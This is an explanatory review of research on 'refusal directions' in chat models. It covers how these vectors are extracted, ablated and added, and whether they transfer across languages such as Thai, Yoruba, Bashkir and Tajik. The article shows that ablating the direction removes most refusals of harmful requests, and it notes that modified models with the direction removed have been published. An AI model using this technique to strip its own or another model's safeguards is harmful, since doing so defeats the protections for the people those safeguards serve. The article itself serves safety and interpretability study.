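# Do the internal directions behind refusal and misalignment transfer across languages, model sizes and fine-tuning?

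## Directions inside a model and the tests of whether they transfer

Chat assistants built on large language models refuse some requests, chiefly those that would help someone do harm. Researchers have found that much of this refusal depends on a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of the model's internal numbers. Pushing the internal state along that vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too, and removing the vector makes it stop refusing many harmful ones. Other researchers have found a similar vector that accompanies *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on a narrow set of bad examples.

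Researchers usually find such a direction using one model and English prompts. The direction transfers if the same vector also works in other settings, such as prompts in Thai or Yoruba, the same model before safety training, a model ten times the size, or a model from another company. If it does, a developer could find a direction once and reuse it to monitor or repair many models. Transfer also matters for safety across languages. It is well documented that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text, and the right remedy depends on whether the mechanism behind refusal in English also operates in those languages.

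### The residual stream, base models and chat models

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Almost every current model is a *transformer*, which is a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector of a few thousand numbers, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Part of each layer also moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. *Activations* are the residual stream's values at a particular layer and token.

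Because layers add to the residual stream, we can measure how much of a given vector the stream contains at any point. For a vector r̂ of length 1, the amount in an activation x is the dot product r̂ᵀx. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that concepts such as truth, sentiment or harm correspond to directions, so that this dot product rises when the concept is present. The hypothesis has many successful applications, but it may not hold for a given concept.

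A *base model* has only been pre-trained, which means it predicts the next token of ordinary text. A *chat model* is the same network after further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Chat models receive each request inside a template, which uses marker tokens to separate the user's turn from the reply. The markers after the request, called *post-instruction tokens*, have no content of their own. The model processes them after the whole request and before it starts to reply, so they are a natural place to look for whatever determines whether it answers or refuses.

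### Extracting a direction, removing it and adding it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the recipe that most later work follows, and it worked on all 13 chat models they tried. They took 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and recorded the model's activations on each. At a given layer and post-instruction token, they averaged each set and subtracted:

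r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is a *difference-in-means direction*. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share on average, such as the format of a request. It keeps harm and anything else that differs between them, like topic or length. The length of the vector r is the distance between the two averages. Researchers divide r by its length to get r̂, which keeps only the direction.

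The recipe gives one such vector for every layer and every post-instruction position, or well over a hundred candidates even for an 8-billion-parameter model. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. As a quick proxy for refusal, they took the log-odds that the model's next token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose removal lowered these log-odds most on harmful prompts, considering only candidates that raised them above zero when added on harmless prompts and whose removal had little effect on the model's predictions there. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction so close to the output may only represent the word "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing that word without revealing anything about refusal.

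A refusal direction is selected from candidate vectors for its causal effect in the source setting. Its success there is therefore partly a result of the selection, and does not guarantee that it will work in other settings. There is also no standard layer at which to look for the direction in a new model. The selected vector came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

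With a direction in hand, there are two interventions. *Ablation* removes the activation's component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the amount of r̂ in x, and subtracting that amount of r̂ leaves zero along the direction and everything else unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the component back in. *Addition* moves the activation along the direction:

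x′ = x + αr

They added the vector only at the layer it came from, with α = 1, which shifts a harmless prompt's activations by exactly the difference between the two averages. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce it.

Both tests need a way to count refusals. Arditi and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but some replies apologised and then gave harmful content, while others gave nothing harmful but never apologised. They therefore added a second score from a classifier that judges whether the reply is safe. Stock phrases also differ between languages, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to collect typical refusal openings in each of the 14 languages they tested for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

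### Recognising harm and refusing

A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is ambiguous because a chat model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. The difference between the two sets' average activations therefore reflects both whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues named the vector the "refusal direction" for what it does, but acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

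In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the other requests were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average even when the model answered them. At the end of the template, closeness depended instead on whether the model refused. Deleting the template's closing tokens also reduced the share of harmful requests refused, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and by 15 to 17 percentage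 points in the other two models.

They then built a direction at each position. The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. The *refusal direction* is the difference between its activations on refused and accepted requests, measured at the end of the template. The two are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, though the harmfulness direction was much less reliable at this in models other than Llama 3.

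Zhao and colleagues ran a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects on the model's answer. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. On harmless requests the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if that direction represents an assessment of harm. Adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This second result is harder to interpret, because "No" also resembles the start of a refusal, and a direction that merely favours refusal-like words would keep the answer at "No" even if the assessment of harm had changed. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, and weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm unchanged.

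In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared two vectors in Gemma 2 9B. One was the usual vector (refused harmful requests minus answered benign ones), and the other isolated refusal among benign requests (refused benign minus answered benign). If activations near the end of the template mainly tracked refusal, the two vectors should be similar, but their cosine similarity was about 0.10. Either the usual contrast captures harm even at that late position, or the model refuses benign requests through a different mechanism. The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues remains unresolved, because they did not study Gemma and because the benign vector was the less stable of the two when re-estimated from fresh samples.

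Because of the same ambiguity, researchers have given two names to nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean and call the result a refusal direction. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, do the same with an extended version of the same dataset, but call the result a harmfulness direction. Removing their vector lowers refusal, so by its effects it is a refusal direction too. Both vectors differ from the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, who read theirs at the end of the request. When two papers appear to disagree about "refusal" or "harmfulness", it helps to check which prompts the researchers contrasted, and at which token.

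### One direction or several

A model may have more than one vector that switches refusal on and off. Joad and colleagues extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including those involving hate speech, crime, incomplete requests, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and requests that treat it as a person. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions re-estimated within one category agreed at about 0.95 or better, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

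Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. At high strength on Gemma, each one raised refusal above 90% on both harmful and benign prompts. Rates that high leave little room for differences, but the results were also close at a tenth of the strength. The style of refusal did vary, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing claims to be only a text-based program.

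Ablation gave a different result. On a pooled test set of harmful prompts that the model normally refuses, removing one category's direction from Gemma stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. The mixed direction also worked better in Llama 3 and Qwen, although a few single-category directions did fairly well in Qwen. These results call for some caution because the paper also reports that removing the direction from its main safety category makes safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing the same direction from Gemma stopped only 2% of refusals.

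Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Adding the vector should raise refusal, and ablating it should lower refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. They found *cones* of such vectors, with up to five dimensions in the models they tested. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights, and every vector in it should work as a refusal direction.

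Testing one vector in a new setting may not show whether the whole refusal mechanism transfers. Suppose refusal in the source model depends on two components, and the extracted vector is a blend dominated by one of them. If the target relies more on the other component, ablating the vector there will have little effect, and this will look like a failure of transfer even though the problem is the choice of vector. If ablation does reduce refusal, the target responds to the dominant component, but the rest of the mechanism may still differ.

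### Three tests of transfer

Studies of transfer use three kinds of evidence, and they often report one as if it settled the others.

The *similar geometry* test compares a direction extracted in the source with one extracted in the target by computing their cosine, aᵀb / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Both vectors must use the same coordinates, as they do for two languages inside one model. Separately trained models have different coordinates, and their vectors may also differ in dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues give 1,536 numbers per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 for the 14-billion one. Comparing directions between separately trained models therefore requires an *activation map*, a learned function from one model's coordinates to the other's. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about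 1/√d in absolute value, or 0.03 and 0.01 for the two Qwen models, so a cosine of 0.1 can be well above chance even though the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

*Readability* is how well the source direction still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the target. Each prompt gets a score, r̂ᵀx, and the usual summary of these scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, can replace the single direction. To test transfer, the probe must be trained in the source and applied in the target, because a probe trained in the target shows only that the information is present there in some form.

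*Causal effect* means ablating or adding the source direction in the target and counting refusals before and after.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another, because each test leaves out something the others depend on. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how widely individual prompts scatter around their averages, so two languages can have parallel directions even when harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily in one of them. Wang and colleagues report roughly this pattern outside English. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even if the shift moves every harmful prompt below the model's refusal threshold.

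A model's activations can also contain readable information that doesn't determine its reply. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed, and their scores along the refusal representation also changed little.

Two directions can have the same causal effect without being geometrically similar. The harmfulness and refusal directions of Zhao and colleagues both induce refusal, although the cosine similarity between them is 0.1. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, but the later layers are non-linear, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.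 Ablating a direction and adding it can also give conflicting results about its effect. In a language where the model already answers most harmful requests, ablation has little refusal left to remove, so addition is the more informative test.

All of these tests need *random-direction controls*. A large enough push along any vector disrupts a model, and a search for stock apologies counts the garbled reply as compliance. A fair control uses random vectors of the same size at the same layers and tokens. Joad and colleagues ran a version of this with randomly chosen internal features and saw much weaker, erratic changes in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their ablations with random vectors. Classifiers need the control too. Aziz and colleagues set a threshold on a random direction using the same few labelled examples they used for their real direction, which separates the direction's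 contribution from that of the labels. Tests that add a vector should report refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, to show whether the vector repaired the model or just made it refuse everything.

### An example in two coordinates

An imaginary model has activations with only two coordinates and refuses whenever the first is at least 2. In English, the average activation is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives r̂ = (1, 0). The refusal threshold is halfway between the first coordinates of the two averages.

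In a second language the harmful average is (1.6, 2) and the harmless average is (0.4, 2). The second coordinate has changed, perhaps because it carries information about the language, but it plays no part in refusal. The difference in means is (1.2, 0), which is parallel to the English one (cosine 1), and the harmful average still scores higher than the harmless one. Yet the average harmful request scores 1.6, below the threshold, so the model answers it. Adding 0.5 along r̂ moves the harmful average to 2.1, which the model refuses, and the harmless average to 0.9, which it still answers. Based on the averages alone, any shift of at least 0.4 and less than 1.6 would have the same effect.

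Individual requests scatter around their averages, and that makes the choice of shift less comfortable. Suppose the scores in both languages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Setting | AUROC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Second language | 0.955 | 21% | under 1% |
| Second language, shifted by 0.5 | 0.955 | 58% | 1% |
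| Second language, shifted by 1.0 | 0.955 | 88% | 12% |
| Second language, shifted by the full English vector (2.0) | 0.955 | over 99% | 79% |

With a shift of 0.5, the model refuses the average harmful request but still fails to refuse 42% of harmful requests. Adding the English vector at full strength, as the original recipe does, makes the model refuse most harmless requests as well. The AUROC is the same in every row for the second language because a shift reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both requires better separation between harmful and harmless requests.

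Aziz and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which harmful requests in low-resource languages remain separable but score lower, and adding the direction restores much of the missing refusal. Some requests in their study were still not refused after the addition, so two coordinates and a threshold don't fully describe real models.

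## Refusal directions across languages

A model represents different languages in the same activation space, so a researcher can apply an English refusal direction directly to Korean prompts. Wang and colleagues used this to compare two hypotheses. The weaker hypothesis is that the English direction works in other languages, but a direction from Thai may not. The stronger is that refusal directions are universal, meaning that any language the model handles well yields a direction that works about equally well in all the others.

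### PolyRefuse and the baseline in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built the *PolyRefuse* dataset by using Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Because the requests are the same in every language, a difference between languages can't come from a different choice of topics. For each language, they followed Arditi and colleagues' method, using 128 prompts of each kind to compute the averages, 32 more harmful prompts to select the direction, and another 572 to measure compliance.

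Before drawing the harmful prompts, they discarded those with a negative refusal score, meaning that the model's first token was more likely to be something other than a typical refusal opening. The harmful average therefore comes from requests the model was inclined to refuse. This filter removes few prompts in English, where the model refuses almost everything in the pool, but it could remove many in a language where the model rarely refuses.

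Machine translation can weaken a request or change its meaning. To check for this, the researchers translated the test prompts back into English and used a sentence-embedding model to compare their meaning with the originals. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest of the 11 languages listed. The Yoruba score could reflect errors in translating into Yoruba or back into English.

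They also translated the replies into English and gave them to WildGuard, an open-source moderation model that judges whether a reply is a refusal. Before any intervention, the compliance rates in some of the languages were:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
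| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they highlight compliance rates above 10%. They apply the label loosely, since German, Chinese and Thai serve as safety-aligned source languages in the main experiment even though Qwen's compliance rate is above 10% in all three. In practice, the label separates languages in which a model refuses most harmful requests from Yoruba, in which it answers most of them.

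### Removing and adding directions from other languages

Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and every model tested from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Gemma 2 9B already answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and ablation raised that to 87%.

Wang and colleagues also tested, on Llama 3.1 8B in English, whether ablation lowers refusal just by damaging the model. Removing the selected vector cut refusal from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing either of two other difference-in-means vectors, taken from layers and tokens that had not been selected, lowered MMLU to about 66 and left refusal at 100% in one case and 55% in the other. So an arbitrary contrast between harmful and harmless prompts doesn't reproduce the selected vector's effect.

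Researchers tested whether refusal directions are universal across languages by using directions from German, Chinese and Thai in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each direction brought compliance in the other languages close to or above 90%. In Gemma, all three raised Yoruba compliance from about 58% to over 90%, so by this test English is not special as a source. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Yoruba direction had little effect in most other languages, though it worked better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

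Adding the English, German or Thai direction had the opposite effect, reducing compliance to near zero in most languages. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced it to exactly 0% in most of them. Yoruba was again less affected, with compliance falling from 58% to 28%. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often adding a direction would also make the models refuse harmless ones.

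In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests. For each of six languages, they averaged the activations for requests the model had answered and subtracted the average for requests it had refused. Subtracting the resulting vector from the activations for answered requests cut compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. Adding it to the activations for refused requests raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%. Since both groups of requests were harmful, the vector can't simply be a marker of harm. But they built and used each vector within a single language, so the results are evidence about what separates refusal from compliance within a language and don't show whether the vector transfers to other languages.

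### Partial replications with other data

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) provide a looser check. They needed models without safety behaviour to retrain, so they took published versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which others had already removed the refusal direction. They tested these on 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Language models had generated the prompts separately in each language instead of translating one English set. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

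Removal raised that rate in all 12 languages, from an average of 10% to 59% for the 8B model and from 3% to 68% for the 70B model. In the 8B model, the rate rose from 0.6% to 75% in English and from 2% to 79% in Polish, but only from 0.7% to 26% in German. German also had one of the lowest rates in the modified 70B model, at 50%. Some of this variation may be due to the prompts, which differ between languages. The paper does not state which language the removed direction came from, and the modified models may differ from the originals in other ways. Still, the result is useful because someone removed one direction for general purposes and refusal weakened in every language tested.

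Aziz and colleagues compared the English direction with one computed from the pooled activations of ten high-resource languages, those with over 1% of the text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. At the best layer, removing the pooled direction cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen 2.5 7B and to below 15% in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This reduced refusal more than removing the English direction did in Qwen and Gemma, and about as much in Llama. The reason may be that each language's direction combines a shared component with a language-specific one, which pooling would cancel out.

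### Parallel directions and shared concepts

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the similarity of refusal directions across languages. They computed the cosine between each source language's refusal direction and the difference-in-means vectors of every other language, at all layers and post-instruction tokens. The cosines were high and peaked near where the source direction came from, at about layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. If two languages have nearly parallel directions, ablating one also removes most of the other.

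Some of this similarity may come from the data. PolyRefuse contains the same prompts translated into every language, so any incidental difference between the harmful and harmless sets recurs in each language and could make the vectors more parallel. The ablation results are better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why ablating a vector that tracked only topic would switch off refusal.

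One plausible reason for a model to use the same refusal direction in Thai and German is that its middle layers represent meaning in a form that depends little on the language of the text. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied this with word translation in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They took the model's internal state from one prompt, such as a German-to-Italian translation, and inserted it at a chosen layer into a different prompt, such as a French-to-Chinese translation of another word. They recorded which word the model produced, and in which language. Because a prompt specifies both a concept and an output language, this shows at which layers the inserted state carries each of them. They concluded that the models represent concepts in a language-independent form. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), belongs to the same line of work on shared meaning.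 If harm, or the decision to refuse, is also such a concept, then directions from different languages should be nearly parallel.

A rival account is that models trained mostly on English often use it as an internal pivot, a view for which Wang and colleagues cite *Do Llamas Work in English?*, by Wendler and colleagues (2024). The success of the German, Chinese and Thai directions is consistent with this account. If the model converts a Thai request into something English-like by the middle layers, then a direction extracted from Thai prompts at those layers is close to the English one, and it will work in German for the same reason. Under both accounts, directions should transfer between any two languages that the model converts well.

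Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the shared band of layers directly in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A probe trained to identify the text's language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, fell to 40% at layer 11 (chance is 17%), and recovered to 96% at layer 18. At layer 11, where information about the language is weakest, the directions separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. When the model wrote out its reasoning about a request in an Indian language, over 90% of the text was in Latin script, which fits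 the account that the model uses English as a pivot.

Kompella and Mahajan also built a refusal direction by contrasting refused and answered requests at the point where the model gives its verdict. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every language, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.15. The harm directions could therefore be parallel across languages even if the mechanisms that later produce refusal differ. Still, adding the harm direction at each step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for random vectors of the same size. They did not test ablation.

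Second, the cosine leaves out length. At layer 11 the English harm vector had a length of 37.4 and the others 22 to 25, so harmful and harmless requests are further apart on average in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study on the disputed question of whether models recognise harm in such languages, uses a measure that includes length. It takes the amount of another language's vector that lies along the English one, as a share of the English vector's length:

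retained share = cosine × (length of the other vector ÷ length of the English vector)

With the Sarvam figures, this gives a range from 0.90 × 22/37.4 ≈ 0.53 to 0.90 × 25/37.4 ≈ 0.60. Although the directions are nearly parallel, a harmful request in an Indian language shifts the model's activations only a little over half as far along the English direction as the same request in English.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

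Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. On the scale of Joshi and colleagues, which runs from 0 (least resourced) to 5 (best resourced), English is in class 5, Polish in 4, Thai in 3 and Yoruba in 2. Ivanova added Belarusian (class 3), Tajik (1) and Bashkir (1), a Turkic language of Russia with about 1.1 million native speakers, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ivanova used Google's paid service for the translations and checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Ivanova is not a native speaker of any of the three added languages and was least confident about Bashkir.

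Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The smaller Qwen model's compliance rate in Thai was similar to the rate in Belarusian, which is in the same resource class.

The English direction worked in all three new languages. Ablating it raised compliance to over 97% in each. Adding it lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, a relative reduction of about 96% in Belarusian and about 53% in each of the other two. Wang and colleagues found a similar relative reduction of 52% for Yoruba in Gemma, where compliance fell from 58% to 28%. The models refuse least in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, and the reduction in these languages was about half that in the others. This pattern may be partly due to chance, because the comparison covers two models and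 different settings.

Next, Ivanova extracted a direction from each of the four languages and ablated each direction in all four. The table gives the compliance rate after each ablation, with the normalised effect Δ in brackets.

| Source of the ablated direction | In English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.0) | 99.8% (1.0) | 97.7% (0.8) | 99.1% (0.9) |
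| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.9) | 95.5% (0.9) | 89.5% (0.1) | 96.5% (0.6) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.0) | 43.9% (0.3) | 72.2% (−1.3) | 84.6% (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.3) | 71.9% (0.6) | 88.6% (0.1) | 92.0% (0.0) |

### Measuring transfer near the ceiling

Raw compliance rates after ablation are misleading when the baseline is high. Ablating the Tajik direction leaves the model's compliance with harmful requests in Tajik at its baseline of 92.0%, while ablating the Belarusian direction raises compliance in English from 4.9% to 93.2%.

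Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base and c_post are the compliance rates before and after ablation. Since 1 − c is the refusal rate, Δ is the proportional fall in refusals. Ablating the English direction in Belarusian raises compliance from 0.24 to 0.99, so Δ = 0.75/0.76 ≈ 0.99, a 99% fall in refusals. Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowers compliance from 0.88 to 0.72, so Δ = −0.16/0.12 ≈ −1.3. Refusals therefore increase by about 130%, from 12% of requests to 28%.

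This corrects for the ceiling, but it makes the denominator small where baseline compliance is high. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in English, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.125 in Tajik. With 572 test prompts, the Tajik values depend on only about 46 baseline refusals and the Bashkir values on about 69. Ivanova's 95% interval for compliance in Tajik after ablating the Tajik direction runs from 89.9% to 94.1%. Even if we treat the baseline as exact, that puts Δ between about −0.26 and 0.26. The scale is also lopsided, because Δ has a maximum of 1 but a minimum of −c_base/(1 − c_base), which is −0.05 in English and −11.5 in Tajik. Averaging Δ over languages would give far too much weight to a few refusals in the languages nearest the ceiling.

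Ivanova concludes that directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. One small exception is that the Belarusian direction had no clear effect in Bashkir, where its interval of 86.9% to 92.1% includes the baseline. The Tajik results fit the conclusion badly. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, with an interval of 30% to 37% in English. These effects are large, and baseline compliance in both languages was low enough to leave room to measure them. The Tajik direction is a weak source overall, but it does affect refusal in other languages.

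### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions are weak

The few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English, but extraction from Bashkir or Tajik prompts fails to find it. Ivanova found that the English direction removed about 80% of refusals in Bashkir and nearly 90% in Tajik, while the Bashkir direction removed none in Bashkir and the Tajik direction none in Tajik. If refusal in these languages used a separate mechanism, their own directions should have worked and the English direction should have failed.

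A badly estimated direction would explain this better, and the extraction procedure gives a specific reason to expect one. It keeps only harmful prompts with a non-negative refusal score. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova report how many prompts survived this filter, but we can make a rough guess. In the extended PolyRefuse that Aziz and colleagues built, each language has 260 harmful training prompts. If the other two studies drew from a pool of that size, and if the model leans towards refusal on about the same share of training prompts as it refuses in the test set, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

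| Source language and model | Harmful requests refused | Expected survivors out of 260 | Effect of ablation in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 205 | strong |
| Belarusian, Qwen 2.5 14B | 75% | 196 | strong, except in Bashkir |
| Korean, Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 184 | strong |
| Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 113 | better than for Yoruba in the other models |
| Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 68 | poor |
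| Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 44 | poor |
| Bashkir, Qwen 2.5 14B | 12% | 31 | slight in Belarusian, none in English |
| Tajik, Qwen 2.5 14B | 8% | 21 | partial in Belarusian and English |

The procedure calls for 128 harmful prompts, and on this estimate only the strong sources have that many. With 21 prompts, the sampling error in the harmful average is about 2.5 times what it would be with 128. If the filter also applies to the 32 validation prompts used to choose the layer and token, the weak sources have too few of those as well. The list of refusal openings is also less reliable, because it consists of first tokens that are distinctive of replies to harmful prompts, and in Tajik most of those replies are not refusals.

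The estimate is crude because the refusal score uses only the first token, so the number of prompts that pass the filter could be quite different. Either study may also have relaxed the filter when prompts ran out. In that case, most of the harmful prompts in the average would be ones that the model answers, and no amount of extra data would make their average represent refusal well. The number of prompts that pass also doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the Tajik direction works better than the Bashkir one despite being computed from fewer refusals.

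Noise distorts an estimated direction more when the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is small. Ivanova measured how well the two kinds of prompt separate into clusters, using the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means that the clusters overlap. English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. The four languages rank in the same order by how strong their directions are as sources for transfer. Aziz and colleagues report something similar for classification. A direction estimated from only a few labelled examples in a low-resource language usually separated harmful from harmless prompts less well than the high-resource direction with a recalibrated threshold, but it improved with more examples.

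Ablating a noisy direction can still weaken refusal. If refusal depends on a shared unit vector s, and the extracted vector has a cosine of c with it, ablating the extracted vector leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the component along s. That fraction is 19% when c = 0.9 and 75% when c = 0.5. The 75% may be enough to sustain a firm refusal but not a borderline one. This fits part of the table. Both weak directions remove more refusals in Belarusian than in English. The model already answers a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian, so many of its refusals there are probably borderline, while in English it answers almost none. The explanation doesn't fit the Bashkir and Tajik columns, where refusals should be even more fragile but the weak directions removed none of them.

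Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir increases refusals from 12% to 28%, which is too large a change to be sampling error. One possible explanation is that ablation sets the component along the vector to zero when zero isn't a neutral value. If harmful Bashkir requests average −1 along the vector and harmless ones −2, ablation moves both to 0, which is further in the harmful direction than either started. Another possibility is that the vector carries information about the language or content of the request, and removing it disrupts the model's processing of the prompt. Ivanova doesn't report ablating random vectors in these languages, which would at least show how unusual a change of this size is.

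Ivanova suggests that the refusal signal for Bashkir and Tajik exists at a different depth. At layer 30, the extraction point for English and Belarusian, the Bashkir direction has a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. The best alignment for Bashkir appears around layers 35 to 40, and for Tajik around layers 20 to 25. A search over every layer and five token positions will always find a best match, so the suggestion needs a causal test, such as extracting a direction from the Bashkir prompts at layer 38 and ablating it.

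Compliance rates are also less informative in these languages, because WildGuard counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is confused or harmless. In a Korean example from Wang and colleagues, the model was asked after ablation for a campaign mocking overweight people and wrote one encouraging them to feel good about their bodies. They describe such cases as a fairly small fraction of the total. In Belarusian, Ivanova reports compliance of 24% before ablation and 99% after, but attack success of 16% and 91%. The gap between the two measures is probably wider in languages that the model writes poorly. Some of the 92% compliance in Tajik may therefore come from requests that the model misread, which contribute nothing useful to a refusal direction.

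A simple experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would extract one English direction from only 20 or 30 refused prompts and another from a set in which the model answers nine out of ten harmful prompts, then ablate each in all four languages. If these English directions are as weak as the Bashkir and Tajik ones, the extraction procedure is enough to explain the dependence on source language. If they still work, the more likely cause is how the model represents requests in Bashkir and Tajik.

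## Why harmful requests in low-resource languages go unrefused

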